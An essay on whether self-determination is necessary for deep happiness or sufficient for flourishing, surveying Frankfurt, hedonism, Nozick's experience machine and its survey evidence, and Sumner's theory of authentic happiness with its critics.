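# Is self-determination necessary for deep human happiness, and is it enough? The problem of autonomous but morally repugnant minds

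## Happiness, self-determination and the two questions about them

Self-determination, or autonomy, means directing one's life by one's own values and decisions. Philosophers disagree over two separate questions about it: whether a person needs it to be deeply happy, and whether it is enough for a flourishing life. Two imagined lives illustrate the difference. A servant lives in a household that has always settled everything for her, from her work to her marriage, and she has been content for decades. If she is as happy as she seems, deep happiness does not require self-determination. A ruler answers to nobody. He has thought hard about what he wants, which includes the terror of his subjects, he has arranged his reign to get it, and on reflection he would change nothing. If his life is still going badly for him, self-determination is not enough for a flourishing life.

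### Happiness and well-being

The word "happiness" can name a state of mind, as "depression" and "tranquillity" do, or a life that goes well for the person who leads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) gives the everyday example of Ned, a happy man whose wife and friends secretly hate him. Someone who learns this can still think Ned was happy, but will no longer think he is doing well. From here on, "happiness" means a lasting state of mind that the person feels, while "well-being" and "flourishing" both mean a life that goes well for the person who leads it.

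Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state happiness is. Some identify it with a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole, some with a surplus of pleasant over unpleasant experience, and some with a person's whole emotional condition. For example, a deeply distressed woman who keeps herself constantly busy may have mostly pleasant experiences, with tearful breakdowns in the odd quiet moment. She might count as happy if happiness is a surplus of pleasure, but not if it is an emotional condition. The word "deeply" in the question about the servant presumably excludes cases like hers, whichever theory is right.

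The classical utilitarians, who judged conduct by the happiness it produces, equated happiness with well-being. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, reconstructs the argument that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick shared: individual welfare is the only thing desirable as an end; welfare consists in happiness; happiness consists in pleasure and the absence of pain; therefore pleasure is the only thing desirable as an end. Anyone who accepts that welfare consists in happiness has to say that Ned is doing well for as long as he stays cheerful. That may be correct, but it is a substantive claim about value that the definitions above do not settle.

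We should also distinguish the causes of a thing from its constituents. Flour is a constituent of bread because it is part of the loaf, whereas the oven's heat is only a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness, people who say that happiness is being with good friends usually mean that friends are a source of happiness. Their remark leaves open what happiness itself is. Friendship may still be a constituent of well-being, and the encyclopedia's entry *Well-Being* includes it among the things that might in themselves make a life good for the person living it.

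Self-determination could likewise be a cause of happiness, a constituent of well-being, or both. This matters because a cause can in principle be replaced. If choosing one's own life matters only because it tends to make people happy, then a kind household that makes them equally happy without it is just as good. If self-determination is a constituent of well-being, another source of happiness cannot replace it, though a life without it could still go well if well-being has several constituents and the person has plenty of the others. Goertzel (2004) faced this issue in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* as a designer of artificial intelligence deciding whether a machine should serve people's happiness or their choices.

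### What makes a will one's own

Nobody chooses all of their desires, so self-determination cannot mean freedom from influence. An account of it has to distinguish influences that take away a person's control over her life from those that merely help to make her who she is. Philosophers broadly agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten self-determination, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports no consensus on why. Three accounts, based on endorsement, history and reason, bear on the servant and the ruler.

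On the endorsement account, which comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a self-determining person must want to be moved by the desires that move her. A craving for a drug is a first-order desire, and a wish to be rid of the craving is a higher-order desire because its object is another desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has both, and when he takes the drug he acts on a desire that he does not want to be moved by. A willing addict, who could not resist the drug but has no objection to taking it, governs himself on the strict version of the account. His higher-order desires can have any origin and any object, and they need not be rational or well-informed.

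But a skilful enough brainwasher could install the endorsement along with the desire. Frankfurt himself did not count every match between the two levels as freedom. In his 1971 paper, as quoted in Pomona College's course notes, he says that a person exercises freedom of the will by securing the match, and may feel the lack of that freedom when they realise that the match is only luck. The account also faces a regress. If a desire becomes mine when I endorse it, something has to make the endorsement mine too, and a further endorsement only moves the problem up a level.

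Historical accounts of self-determination respond to worries about brainwashing by requiring that a person's values reached her without manipulation. Suppose that the servant's upbringing left her unable to question her own attitudes. Even if she warmly approved of her life, her "programmers" (the encyclopedia's word) would be governing it. But it is hard to say which upbringings count as manipulation. All education shapes people before they can consent to it, and defining manipulation as the kind of shaping that destroys self-government would be circular. It is also not obvious that the origin of a person's desires determines whether they are her own. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, raises the possibility that a desire is truly part of a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, and not because she freely adopted it.

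On the reason-based account, a person must be able to recognise what counts for and against her motives and adjust them accordingly. This account has a weaker and a stronger version, and the difference matters a good deal for the ruler. The weaker version requires only that a person reason well from what she already believes and wants, even if she is wrong about many things, including what is worth doing. The stronger version requires her to be responsive to the reasons there really are. Knutzen (2020) defends a stronger version in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, based on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values.

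Othello is a difficult case for the stronger version. He kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has betrayed him. If he was too jealous or too vain to be able to weigh the evidence in her favour, he governed himself badly, but he still seems to be the author of what he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* sets out a Kantian reply that responding to reasons just is responding to demands we impose on ourselves, so a failure to respond is a failure of self-government. But this reply risks excusing every wrongdoer. Kant avoided that result only by appealing to a choice, with no further ground, to defy the laws of one's own reason.

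Some philosophers add a stricter condition, that causes outside a person's control must not determine her motives. If determinism is true, no one meets this condition, including the servant and the ruler, so it does little to settle whether self-determination is necessary or enough for deep happiness.

### The two claims and the argument against sufficiency

The necessity claim is that no one can be deeply happy without self-determination. The sufficiency claim is that self-determination alone makes a life a flourishing one. Written as conditionals, they run as follows:

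- Necessity: if a person is deeply happy, then that person is self-determined.
- Sufficiency: if a person is self-determined, then that person's life is a flourishing one.

Neither claim implies the other. Self-determination could be necessary but not sufficient if all deeply happy people direct their own lives, but some people who direct their own lives do so badly and do not flourish. It could be sufficient but not necessary if everyone who directs their own life flourishes, but the servant, who does not direct hers, is still deeply happy. The claims also concern different goods, since the necessity claim is about happiness as a state of mind and the sufficiency claim is about how a life goes. Even if happiness is the same as well-being, as the utilitarians held, whether it requires self-determination is a separate question from whether self-determination guarantees it.

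The word "can" makes the necessity claim strong, so a single clear case of deep happiness without self-determination would refute it. A finding that people with more control over their lives are happier on average would be consistent with the claim but would not establish it, because many servants could still be happy.

A single case is also enough against sufficiency, and the argument has a simple form:

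1. A certain mind is fully self-determined.
2. That mind does not flourish.
3. Therefore self-determination is not enough for flourishing.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the sufficiency claim must deny (1) or (2). The claim that self-determination by itself makes a life go well covers possible lives as well as actual ones, so the mind in question can be imaginary as long as it is possible.

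A cruel ruler is a harder case than ordinary misfortune for the claim that self-determination is enough for deep happiness. A woman whose illness leaves her in unrelenting agony may direct her life as far as anyone could, and her life still goes badly. But a defender can restrict the claim to people whose lives actually go as they direct them, and say that illness has taken this woman's life out of her control. Nothing thwarts the ruler, so if his life goes badly, the fault must lie in what he has chosen.

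Whether premise (1) is true of him depends on what makes a will one's own. He endorses his desires, so he passes Frankfurt's test. He passes the historical test unless somebody trained him in cruelty, and he passes the weaker test of reason if his cruelty follows from what he believes and wants. Only the stronger test of reason gives a defender of sufficiency much basis for denying the premise. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes the same division among theorists of autonomy. Some allow any values, as long as the person accepts them on her own. Others require a capacity to correct one's values by objective or fully reasonable standards, and may take morally flawed values as a sign that autonomy is missing. A defender who takes the second view saves the sufficiency claim by narrowing what "self-determination" means. She then has to explain why failing to see moral reasons is a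 failure to govern oneself, and not simply a moral failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy assumes the opposite, that someone who cannot tell right from wrong may still be governing herself.

Premise (2) depends on what well-being is, and theories of well-being are mainly divided into subjective and objective ones. On a subjective theory, how well a life goes for someone depends on her own feelings, desires or attitudes. Subjective theorists include hedonists, who think well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists, who think it is getting what one wants. On an objective theory, some things benefit a person whatever she feels about them, so a contented couch potato who wants nothing more may still be doing poorly. Knowledge and friendship are common examples of such things. Objective theorists have to answer a requirement stated by the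 philosopher Peter Railton, that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling if she were rational and aware. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, describes this requirement as widely accepted. A problem for subjective theorists is that Genghis Khan may have had an excellent life if what matters is getting what one wants, which many people find hard to believe.

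Subjective theorists need not reject (2), and objective theorists need not accept it. A hedonist will accept (2) if the ruler is privately miserable. An objective theorist might include autonomy on her list of goods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being allows, perhaps with knowledge and achievement. By that list, a clever and successful tyrant's life could go fairly well for him. To support (2), she has to name some good that he lacks, such as friendship or moral virtue, and show that its absence is bad enough *for him* to outweigh the goods he has.

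Those two words matter because (2) is easily misread as the claim that the ruler is a bad man, which nobody disputes. Giving money to a charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. Whether cruelty is bad for the cruel person is likewise an open question. Raibley points out that if well-being were the same thing as moral virtue, the wicked could not flourish, and the virtuous could not have lives that went badly for them. Aristotle did hold that a person's well-being consists in virtue, but he argued for it, partly through long portraits of virtuous and vicious lives. Premise (2) needs an argument of that kind, not just disgust at the ruler.

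## The view that happiness is a feeling and self-determination only a means to it

Hedonists would call the contented servant happy, whoever arranged her life. According to hedonism about happiness, a person's happiness consists entirely of enjoyable experiences, each of which counts according to its intensity and duration. If that is right, self-determination is not necessary for deep happiness, because an experience can be intense and lasting whoever brought it about. Hedonism about well-being is a separate view, on which only pleasure and pain count toward well-being. In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) defends hedonism about happiness as it stands, but thinks hedonism needs amending before it is equally plausible as an account of well-being.

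### Why choosing might matter only as a means

Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* bases hedonism on an "experience requirement", the claim that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how her experiences feel. Two women's lives could feel exactly alike at every moment even though one chose her career and her husband and the other only believes that she did. The second woman's family secretly made sure that every alternative fell through. The experience requirement implies that neither woman is better off than the other. If the second woman found out, she might be furious, but a hedonist could count that as a harm because her experience would have changed.

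A hedonist also has to explain why people care so much about choosing. The usual explanation is that choosing tends to make them happier. Most adults know their own tastes better than anyone else does, so they get more of what they enjoy when they choose for themselves. Taking orders is often humiliating, and people who are free to leave a bad job or marriage can escape a great deal of misery. Psychologists would have to establish how large these benefits are. Choice does seem to lose its appeal when they are absent. For example, a diner who cannot read the menu would do better to let a friend order. People also come to want a means for its own sake. A man who has spent forty years making money may go on wanting more when he has nothing left to buy, but few would say that the money itself makes his life better.

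This explains why people would value choice even if it were only a means, but it does not show that choice *is* only a means. The menu example is a poor test because a diner who cannot tell the dishes apart is hardly directing anything by pointing at one. The same reasoning would also make friendship a mere means, since friends are usually a source of pleasure. A reader who is sure that friendship matters in itself therefore has grounds to distrust the reasoning. The case for the view thus depends mainly on the experience requirement.

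### Pleasure as a sensation and pleasure as an attitude

Fred Feldman, an American philosopher who defends hedonism, builds his theory on attitudinal pleasure, which a person has when she is glad about something or enjoys it. This differs from a pleasant sensation, such as the one a warm bath produces. A woman who is pleased that her daughter has passed an exam may have no particular sensation at all, and a patient under a local anaesthetic can be very glad that she feels nothing. A bath and a chess victory feel very different, and the attitude view makes it easier to say what they have in common. Bramble nevertheless argues that hedonists should treat pleasure as a felt quality.

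The attitude view does not make self-determination part of happiness. Being pleased about one's life sounds a little like endorsing it, but an attitude need not depend on a choice. The servant can be glad that her children are healthy and that the garden is in flower, although she chose neither her husband nor the house. A drug or an upbringing could produce gladness as readily as it could produce a sensation.

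Feldman describes a version of his theory that gives more weight to pleasure in things that are true. A hedonist who accepts it can say that Ned, whose wife secretly hates him, is doing less well than he feels. But this version adjusts only for truth, and the servant may have no false beliefs about her household.

### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) contains the best-known objection to hedonism about well-being. Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are floating in a tank with electrodes on your brain. You choose the experiences beforehand, from a large library if you lack ideas. He asks whether you should plug in for life.

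Nozick published a second version in 1989, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes at length. You will not remember plugging in, so the knowledge that your triumphs are artificial cannot spoil them. Other people can use machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside, and the beings who run the machines are trustworthy. These conditions are meant to leave your own good as the only thing at stake. The argument then runs:

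1. If only experience matters to well-being, a life in the machine is better for a person than a less pleasant life outside it.
2. A life in the machine is not better for her.
3. Therefore something other than experience matters to well-being.

The support for (2) is that most readers would refuse to plug in. That does not prove (2), since most people also want money, which does not show that money is good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that living in reality is good for them. A better explanation of the refusals would then undermine the argument.

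Even if the argument is sound, it does not show that the missing good is choice. Someone who plugs in may do so freely, and she picks what will happen to her, which the servant never did. In the 1974 version she also comes out every two years. She lacks contact with the real world, which is a separate matter. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who notes that people in ordinary virtual reality "make real choices rather than simply living out a script." So a person can make real choices in an unreal world, while the servant has hardly any despite living in the real one. A reader who refuses Nozick's machine may dislike the unreality, the script or both.

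The argument also does not show that the person in the tank is unhappy. Nozick stipulates that she enjoys her experiences, and his objection works only if her life lacks something even so. If happiness is a state of mind, a critic who uses the machine against hedonism about well-being has already granted that she is happy. A version of the machine in which somebody else chose her experiences would then be a counterexample to the claim that self-determination is necessary.

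### What people say about the machine

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, put Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 (84%) chose reality. Many of their reasons had little to do with the value of reality. About a third of those who refused the machine did not accept the scenario as described, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people.

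Another possible explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He then offers you a choice, quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), between going back to your real life and staying connected with the memory of this conversation removed.

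De Brigard gave the story to undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that 24 students received each version. When the story did not describe the real life, 54% wanted to return to it. The share was 13% when the real life was in a maximum-security prison and 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should choose to leave a machine on learning that they are in one. Only about half did, even when their real life was in Monaco. The prison version is weaker evidence, because a pleasant illusion is preferable to prison on almost any theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13% as De Brigard's result without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. The groups were also small. A result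 of 50% from 24 people is compatible with a true figure between roughly 30% and 70%.

Basil Smith, another philosopher, explained De Brigard's results differently, arguing that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know, and that it is not irrational to mind this. Weijers followed this up by asking American adults about a machine that offered a far more enjoyable life than their ordinary one. Of 140 people, 42% thought that accepting a permanent place would be best for them. Another 101 people read the same story but were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of them favoured accepting. Many people who refuse the machine seem to do so because they don't want to leave the people they love.

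Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the story also makes status quo bias favour the machine. Weijers had tried to remove the bias from both sides with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now settle in one or the other. Of about eighty students, 54.5% said the machine would be best for him.

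They could give that answer without being hedonists, because they may think that reality is good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure is better. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of the 81 people given this version on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, 73 chose reality.

The trouble with this test is that Boris now gives up nothing for reality, so anyone who even slightly suspects that it matters should choose it. Rowland also did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 said, when asked to explain their answer, that it made no difference. So people do seem to give reality some weight, but the result cannot show how much, or that they would give up any pleasure for it.

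Later results vary a good deal with the wording. Hindriks and Douven found in 2018 that 29% of people favoured a machine, whereas 53% favoured a pill that gives similar pleasure without replacing the world around them. In 2021 Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant pure pleasure, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% called it a good future that we should want to achieve, though a question about everyone's future probably draws on people's moral views as well as their views about well-being. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. Weijers concludes more cautiously that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter, and that seems about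 right.

None of these researchers set out to measure the value of choice, but two of Weijers's surveys nearly do so. In his 2011 story, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". In the 2012 version, they only felt as if they did. With real decisions, 75 of 124 students (60%) would have put Boris in the machine, compared with 54.5% when the decisions were an illusion. A gap that small between groups of this size could easily be chance, so the surveys were too small to show whether losing real choice made students less willing to choose the machine.

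### Wanting and liking

All these surveys ask what people would choose, for themselves or for someone else. Kent Berridge and other neuroscientists have found that wanting something (the motivation to get it) and liking it (the pleasure of having it) depend on overlapping but separate processes in the brain. To measure liking in animals, researchers watch their faces. Rats and human babies lick their lips at sugar water and gape at bitter water, and hungry rats respond more strongly to sweetness than full ones. A good measure of wanting is how hard an animal will work for a reward.

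Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, largely drives wanting. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food and are less easily distracted from it, but they show no more pleasure when they get it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine-producing cells, find chocolate milk as pleasant as other people do. Drugs that block dopamine reduce people's desire for more amphetamine but do not reduce their pleasure from it. Rats that run short of salt for the first time want an intensely salty taste they have never enjoyed before.

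It follows that we cannot infer a person's happiness from her choices. Someone may not want a life she would greatly enjoy, just as an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives her any pleasure. Getting everything she chooses may bring a woman very little enjoyment, and the servant may enjoy a great deal that she would never have chosen. So a refusal to enter the machine is poor evidence that life in it would be unhappy.

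Matthew Silverstein argues that a desire for pleasure lies behind all our other desires, even in people who refuse the machine. The salt-starved rats wanted something that had never given them pleasure, which is hard to reconcile with this view if people are similar. But a hedonist can give up this claim about motivation and still hold that pleasure is the only thing good for us, whatever we want.

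The dopamine experiments do not explain away the refusals either. They are about cravings for food and drugs, and a considered judgement that one would rather live in the real world may have quite different origins.

### A contented life without choices

Suppose doctors fit a newborn girl with an implant that keeps her calm, cheerful and affectionate for life. Other people decide where she lives, what she eats and how she spends each day. She never makes a decision or wishes to, and she has no buried distress. A hedonist about happiness has to say that she can be fully happy, and a hedonist about well-being has to add that her life need not lack anything that would make it better for her.

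A hedonist can make this easier to accept. When we imagine the girl's life, we probably imagine ourselves in it, and we would be bored and resentful. Control over another person also makes neglect and abuse more likely, so a hedonist has strong practical reasons to protect people's choices and to distrust anyone who offers such an implant. But those are reasons to guard against probable harms, and none of those harms occur in this case.

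The hedonist's verdict is believable as a claim about happiness. If the implant produces the same lasting state of mind that other people get from good marriages and absorbing work, it is hard to see why we shouldn't call her happy. Even if deep happiness includes a sense of having made one's own life, as an opponent might reply, that sense is also a feeling, and a better implant could produce it. The claim about well-being is much harder to believe. Sumner rejects it because he holds that well-being requires a person's satisfaction with her life to be informed and her own.

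## The view that happiness counts only when it is the person's own

Sumner can agree with the hedonist that the contented servant is happy, because on his theory her happiness does not settle how well her life is going. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he equates well-being with "authentic happiness", meaning satisfaction with one's life that is both informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, quotes the book at length and points out that Sumner keeps the hedonists' experience requirement. Sumner adds the two conditions because he does not think a pleasant experience is enough.

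### Informed and autonomous satisfaction

Sumner takes happiness to be a judgement together with a feeling. A happy person thinks that her life measures up to her own standards and feels fulfilled by it. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, notes that her satisfaction with particular parts of her life matters as well as her satisfaction with the whole.

The information condition deals with people like Ned, who are deceived about their own lives. Sumner's test is whether learning the truth would change Ned's assessment of his life. If it would devastate him, his satisfaction counts for much less than he thinks, even if he never finds out. If he would not mind, it counts in full. Only facts about the parts of life that matter to him are relevant, and he decides how much they matter. Sumner gives the example of losing the religious faith he held as a young man, which did not lead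 him to conclude that his believing years had gone any worse for him.

The information condition does not help with people who know the facts of their lives but have learned to expect very little. In 1987 the economist Amartya Sen described such people, including a beggar without hope and a housewife dominated by her husband. They "take pleasure in small mercies" in order to survive. Philosophers call this adaptive preference formation. It is a serious problem for any theory that measures well-being by satisfaction alone, because under such a theory a government could raise the well-being of the poor by teaching them to want less.

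Sumner answers that such people have never had the chance to form their own values. When they say they are satisfied, they are judging their lives by standards that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered. He rejects objective standards for well-being, so he can't simply call theirs wrong. The autonomy condition is meant to let him distrust a woman's contentment without telling her what she ought to value. He argues that living up to a moral ideal does not settle whether a life is good for the person, and that it is circular to require that her life be truly good for her. Neera Badhwar, who defends objective standards, thinks both arguments fail.

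### Two contented servants

Whether the servant meets the autonomy condition depends on how she acquired her values. Suppose one servant grew up in the household, where the family taught her that it was wicked to want anything for herself and punished servants who asked questions. Another worked in a town for ten years, disliked managing on her own, and joined the household because she prefers to leave decisions to other people. Both know how other women live, and they are equally content. On Sumner's theory, the second woman's life is going well for her, but we cannot judge how well the first woman's life is going from her contentment, because she judges her life by standards that are not her own.

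This supports a modified necessity claim, that a person without autonomy may be happy but her happiness does not show that her life is going well. It does not support the original claim, since the first servant is still happy. Sumner's kind of autonomy also requires less than full self-determination. Other people make both women's decisions, but the second woman's values are her own. Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, notes that a person can authentically hold even the values of subservience and obedience.

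It is less clear what the theory implies about the first servant's well-being. Petersen reads autonomy as a necessary condition of well-being, which would mean that the servant has none. Mathison asked Sumner about this and reports that he considers her level of well-being undefined. That is awkward because Sen thought the people he described were badly off, and leaving their well-being undefined is inconsistent with that judgment. The theory also fails a test Sumner sets for other theories, that a complete theory should give a person's level of well-being in any situation.

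The two conditions apply only to beings that can meet them. A dog or a baby cannot assess its life, so Sumner counts its enjoyment without applying them. This is sensible, but it causes a problem in the case of the girl whose implant has kept her cheerful since birth. Her happiness does not count if the implant left her able to form values of her own but gave her no occasion to. If it destroyed that ability, she seems to be in the same position as a baby, and her happiness counts in full. The more thorough manipulation would then leave her better off. Sumner could reply that the conditions also apply to anyone who would have had the ability by now without interference. That seems right, but it means judging her life by a standard she has never held.

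### Whether happiness needs the conditions

Many people feel sure that a deceived man's life is going badly. Petersen suggests they may be failing to imagine the case properly. In real life somebody would let the secret slip, and the man would be miserable when he found out. Petersen adds in a note that the same failure could explain why people deny that a happy slave is doing well.

This objection is weaker against the example of the two servants. They live in the same house and are equally content, so a reader who imagines hidden misery in the first should also imagine it in the second. If the first still seems worse off, hidden misery cannot be the explanation. A reader who sees no difference between them will side with Petersen.

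Petersen also asks us to suppose that the deceived man does not want to know the truth, in case it spoils his pleasure. He guesses that more people would then hesitate to deny that the man is doing well. But a man may leave a letter unopened because he knows its contents would devastate him. Such a man would fail Sumner's test, which concerns how he would react to the truth.

A case about hospital visits is harder to answer. Two patients are dying, and you have time to visit only one. The first would be very happy to see you because he would think you had come out of affection. In fact, you don't like him and would be there only to ease your conscience. The second knows that you don't like him and would enjoy the visit a little. Sumner believes that only well-being matters morally. If the first patient's happiness adds nothing to his well-being, it gives you no reason to visit him, so you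 should visit the second.

Petersen aims this case at the information condition, but it works just as well against the autonomy condition. Suppose you could give the first servant a joyful afternoon or the second a slightly better cup of tea. If the first servant's joy does not count, you should choose the tea. Sumner could avoid this conclusion by letting inauthentic happiness count, but less than authentic happiness. Petersen rightly replies that the conditions would then no longer be necessary for well-being. But Sumner could still say that the same amount of happiness benefits the second servant more than the first, which is most of what made his theory attractive.

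### Who decides whether a person's happiness is her own

Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's account of the two conditions commits him to extreme subjectivism. The information condition is open to this charge because, if Ned decides how much the deception matters, he loses nothing when everyone he loves is deceiving him, provided he is indifferent enough.

Mathison finds another odd result in Sumner's view. Suppose the truth would devastate Ned. Sumner already rates Ned's well-being as low as it would be if he knew, so finding out leaves him no worse off than he was the day before. Mathison suggests lowering the rating only halfway before Ned finds out, so that the discovery can still make him worse off.

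The best reply to Bognar is that nobody can waive the autonomy condition. A man in a sect may say he does not mind having been indoctrinated, but Mathison points out that this statement would itself lack authenticity, because the indoctrination may be why he does not mind. So the first servant cannot make her contentment count by saying she does not care where her values came from. To that extent, the theory is less subjective than Bognar suggests.

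Sumner still needs a way to tell whether the servant's values are her own. He does not commit himself to a full account of autonomy, but he favours something like the test that the philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991. On that test, a value is a person's own if she would not have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how she was acquiring it, under conditions that allowed her to reflect. This makes the servant's own judgement decisive again, though under better conditions. Sumner could use an outside standard instead, but he would then give up the authority of the person's own point of view, which is much of the appeal of a subjective theory.

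### Values that are one's own but too narrow

Hawkins argues that Christman's test fails some of the people it should protect. In her version of Sen's example of the housewife, the woman has loving parents in a culture that expects women to obey. As a child she may not speak to neighbours who think differently, and her school severely punishes girls who show independence. As an adult she eats what the men leave, and she is usually exhausted and often lonely. Her values still pass the test, because she probably would not have resisted her schooling even if she had reflected on it. She trusted her parents and teachers and had not yet learned to be suspicious of one-sided teaching.

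Learning where a value came from sometimes undermines it. Hawkins describes a scene in Deepa Mehta's film *Water* (2005), in which a young man tells an older Hindu widow that the rules confining widows exist to save families the cost of feeding them. She is shocked at first, but by the end of the film she is willing to ask him to help a child widow escape. Still, Hawkins's argument requires only one possible woman who would react differently.

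A stricter test of authenticity might rule out values shaped by the housewife's school, so Hawkins retells the story without the school. In the new version, the parents simply believe that women should obey, and their daughter learns this from them the way children learn most things. Her values seem as authentic as anyone's, yet they still keep her in a bad life.

Hawkins makes a similar point with Quoyle, a character in Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*. His wife steals from him and openly takes lovers, but he still adores her. In Hawkins's altered version, Quoyle has no history of abuse but was born unusually sensitive to rejection. He has absorbed his parents' admiration for handsome, assertive men, and because he is awkward and shy, he comes to think he is worthless. He knows he could get a divorce. Telling him about his good qualities may not help, because a sense of worthlessness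 often survives evidence against it. Nobody manipulated him, and the sensitivity is part of who he is.

Sumner could also require adequate self-esteem, but he would have to say how much is adequate. Hawkins thinks we mostly judge this by whether a person's choices look good for her. If so, we would already need a view about what is good for her, and on a subjective theory that view is supposed to come from the person herself.

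A defender of Sumner can point out that the housewife is lonely and Quoyle is miserable, so neither is flourishing on Sumner's theory, whether or not their values are their own. Hawkins anticipates this objection and answers that a theory of well-being also has to rank lives, and someone who expects very little may rate a terrible life as only slightly disappointing. That is a good answer, but it limits what her cases show about the servant. If a servant is healthy, rested and cheerful, and her values are her own, it is much less obvious that her life is bad and she cannot see it.

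Hawkins keeps the idea that a good life must seem good from the inside, but drops the requirement that people be able to recognise it as better from their current perspective. The housewife would appreciate a healthier, freer life if she were living it and had values to match, and for Hawkins that is enough to make it better for her. In a later paper, Hawkins sketches a subjective theory without this usual requirement.

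But a free woman might equally appreciate a life of service if she lived one and had values that suited it. Hawkins can distinguish the two cases by pointing to the housewife's suffering, which her values prevent her from taking seriously. The contented servant is not suffering, though, so this reply gives no clear reason to think that freedom would be better for her.

### Happiness that fits a person's nature

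In *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing*, Haybron (2008) borrows the term "authentic happiness" from Sumner but bases well-being on self-fulfilment. He takes happiness to be a person's emotional condition and thinks each of us has an emotional nature that a given way of life may or may not suit. According to a review of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, he means the particular individual's nature, whereas older theories of this type appealed to human nature in general.

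Haybron and Sumner would disagree about a third servant, who is sociable and restless by temperament. She used to work in a busy market, where she was far livelier, but entered a quiet household out of duty. She knows what she gave up, her values are her own, and she feels satisfied with her life. Sumner has to say that her life is going well for her. Haybron can say that it leaves an important part of her unfulfilled, even if no amount of reflection would change her mind. He thinks that well-being does not depend wholly on what people think or would think, and that our emotional natures do not always match our values.

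Haybron and Sumner may also disagree about the servant whose family indoctrinated her. If she is placid and fond of domestic life, Haybron has a reason, independent of the standards her family gave her, to think that the household suits her. He need not conclude that she is flourishing, because he also requires authenticity. Sumner's only evidence that the household suits her is her satisfaction, which he has already set aside.

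Haybron's theory deals well with Quoyle, whose nature presumably does not suit him to humiliation. It also carries a risk, because people in power have often claimed that their servants were born to serve, and the claim is hard to check when the servants have never lived any other way. The girl with the implant raises a further problem, because her implant gives her a placid emotional nature from birth and then fulfils it. To deny that she is flourishing in this respect, Haybron would need to explain what makes an emotional nature a person's own, which is the question theorists of autonomy ask about desires.

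### Misery that somebody else produced

In 1996 Sumner treated unhappiness as the mirror image of happiness, so that a life goes badly for someone when she *authentically* finds it unsatisfying. Mathison objects with the case of George, an optimist who joins a cult. Its leader teaches that life is nasty and brutish and that the world is about to end. George believes this and becomes more miserable every day, but he is judging his life by the leader's standards. If inauthentic misery counts for less, George's indoctrination makes him better off than he feels. Calling his well-being undefined is not much better, because then we cannot say the cult has made his life worse.

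The information condition has the same problem. In Petersen's example, a stranger points a toy gun at your head and says he will shoot you after counting to ten. You would not be frightened if you knew it was a toy, but it is very hard to believe that those ten seconds were not bad for you at the time.

Mathison also describes a prince who grew up with such fine food and wine that he thinks a merely lavish dinner means his life is going terribly. If the dinner really made him despair, the despair would be bad for him, however silly its cause. If we are inclined to say that he is better off than he thinks, that may be because we doubt that he feels very bad.

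Mathison concludes that Sumner should drop the autonomy condition for unhappiness, and reports that Sumner now thinks the matter less straightforward than he did in 1996. If Sumner drops the condition for unhappiness alone, manipulated misery will count in full while manipulated happiness will count for nothing. Suppose the indoctrinated servant has 300 cheerful days a year and 65 miserable ones, all of the same intensity, with each cheerful day scored as +1 and each miserable day as −1. A hedonist gives her year a score of 300 − 65 = 235. If only her misery counts, the score is −65, which implausibly makes her year worse than having no experiences at all, though she is cheerful on more than four days out of five.

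If her cheerful days counted for half, the score would be 150 − 65 = 85. Counting manipulated happiness at a discount therefore avoids the absurd result and also gives you some reason to visit the first patient in Petersen's hospital. Mathison reports that Feldman accepts a discount for lack of autonomy. Sumner, however, would have difficulty saying who should set the size of the discount. The servant cannot set it because her standards are not her own, and Sumner thinks it patronising to impose an objective standard on her.

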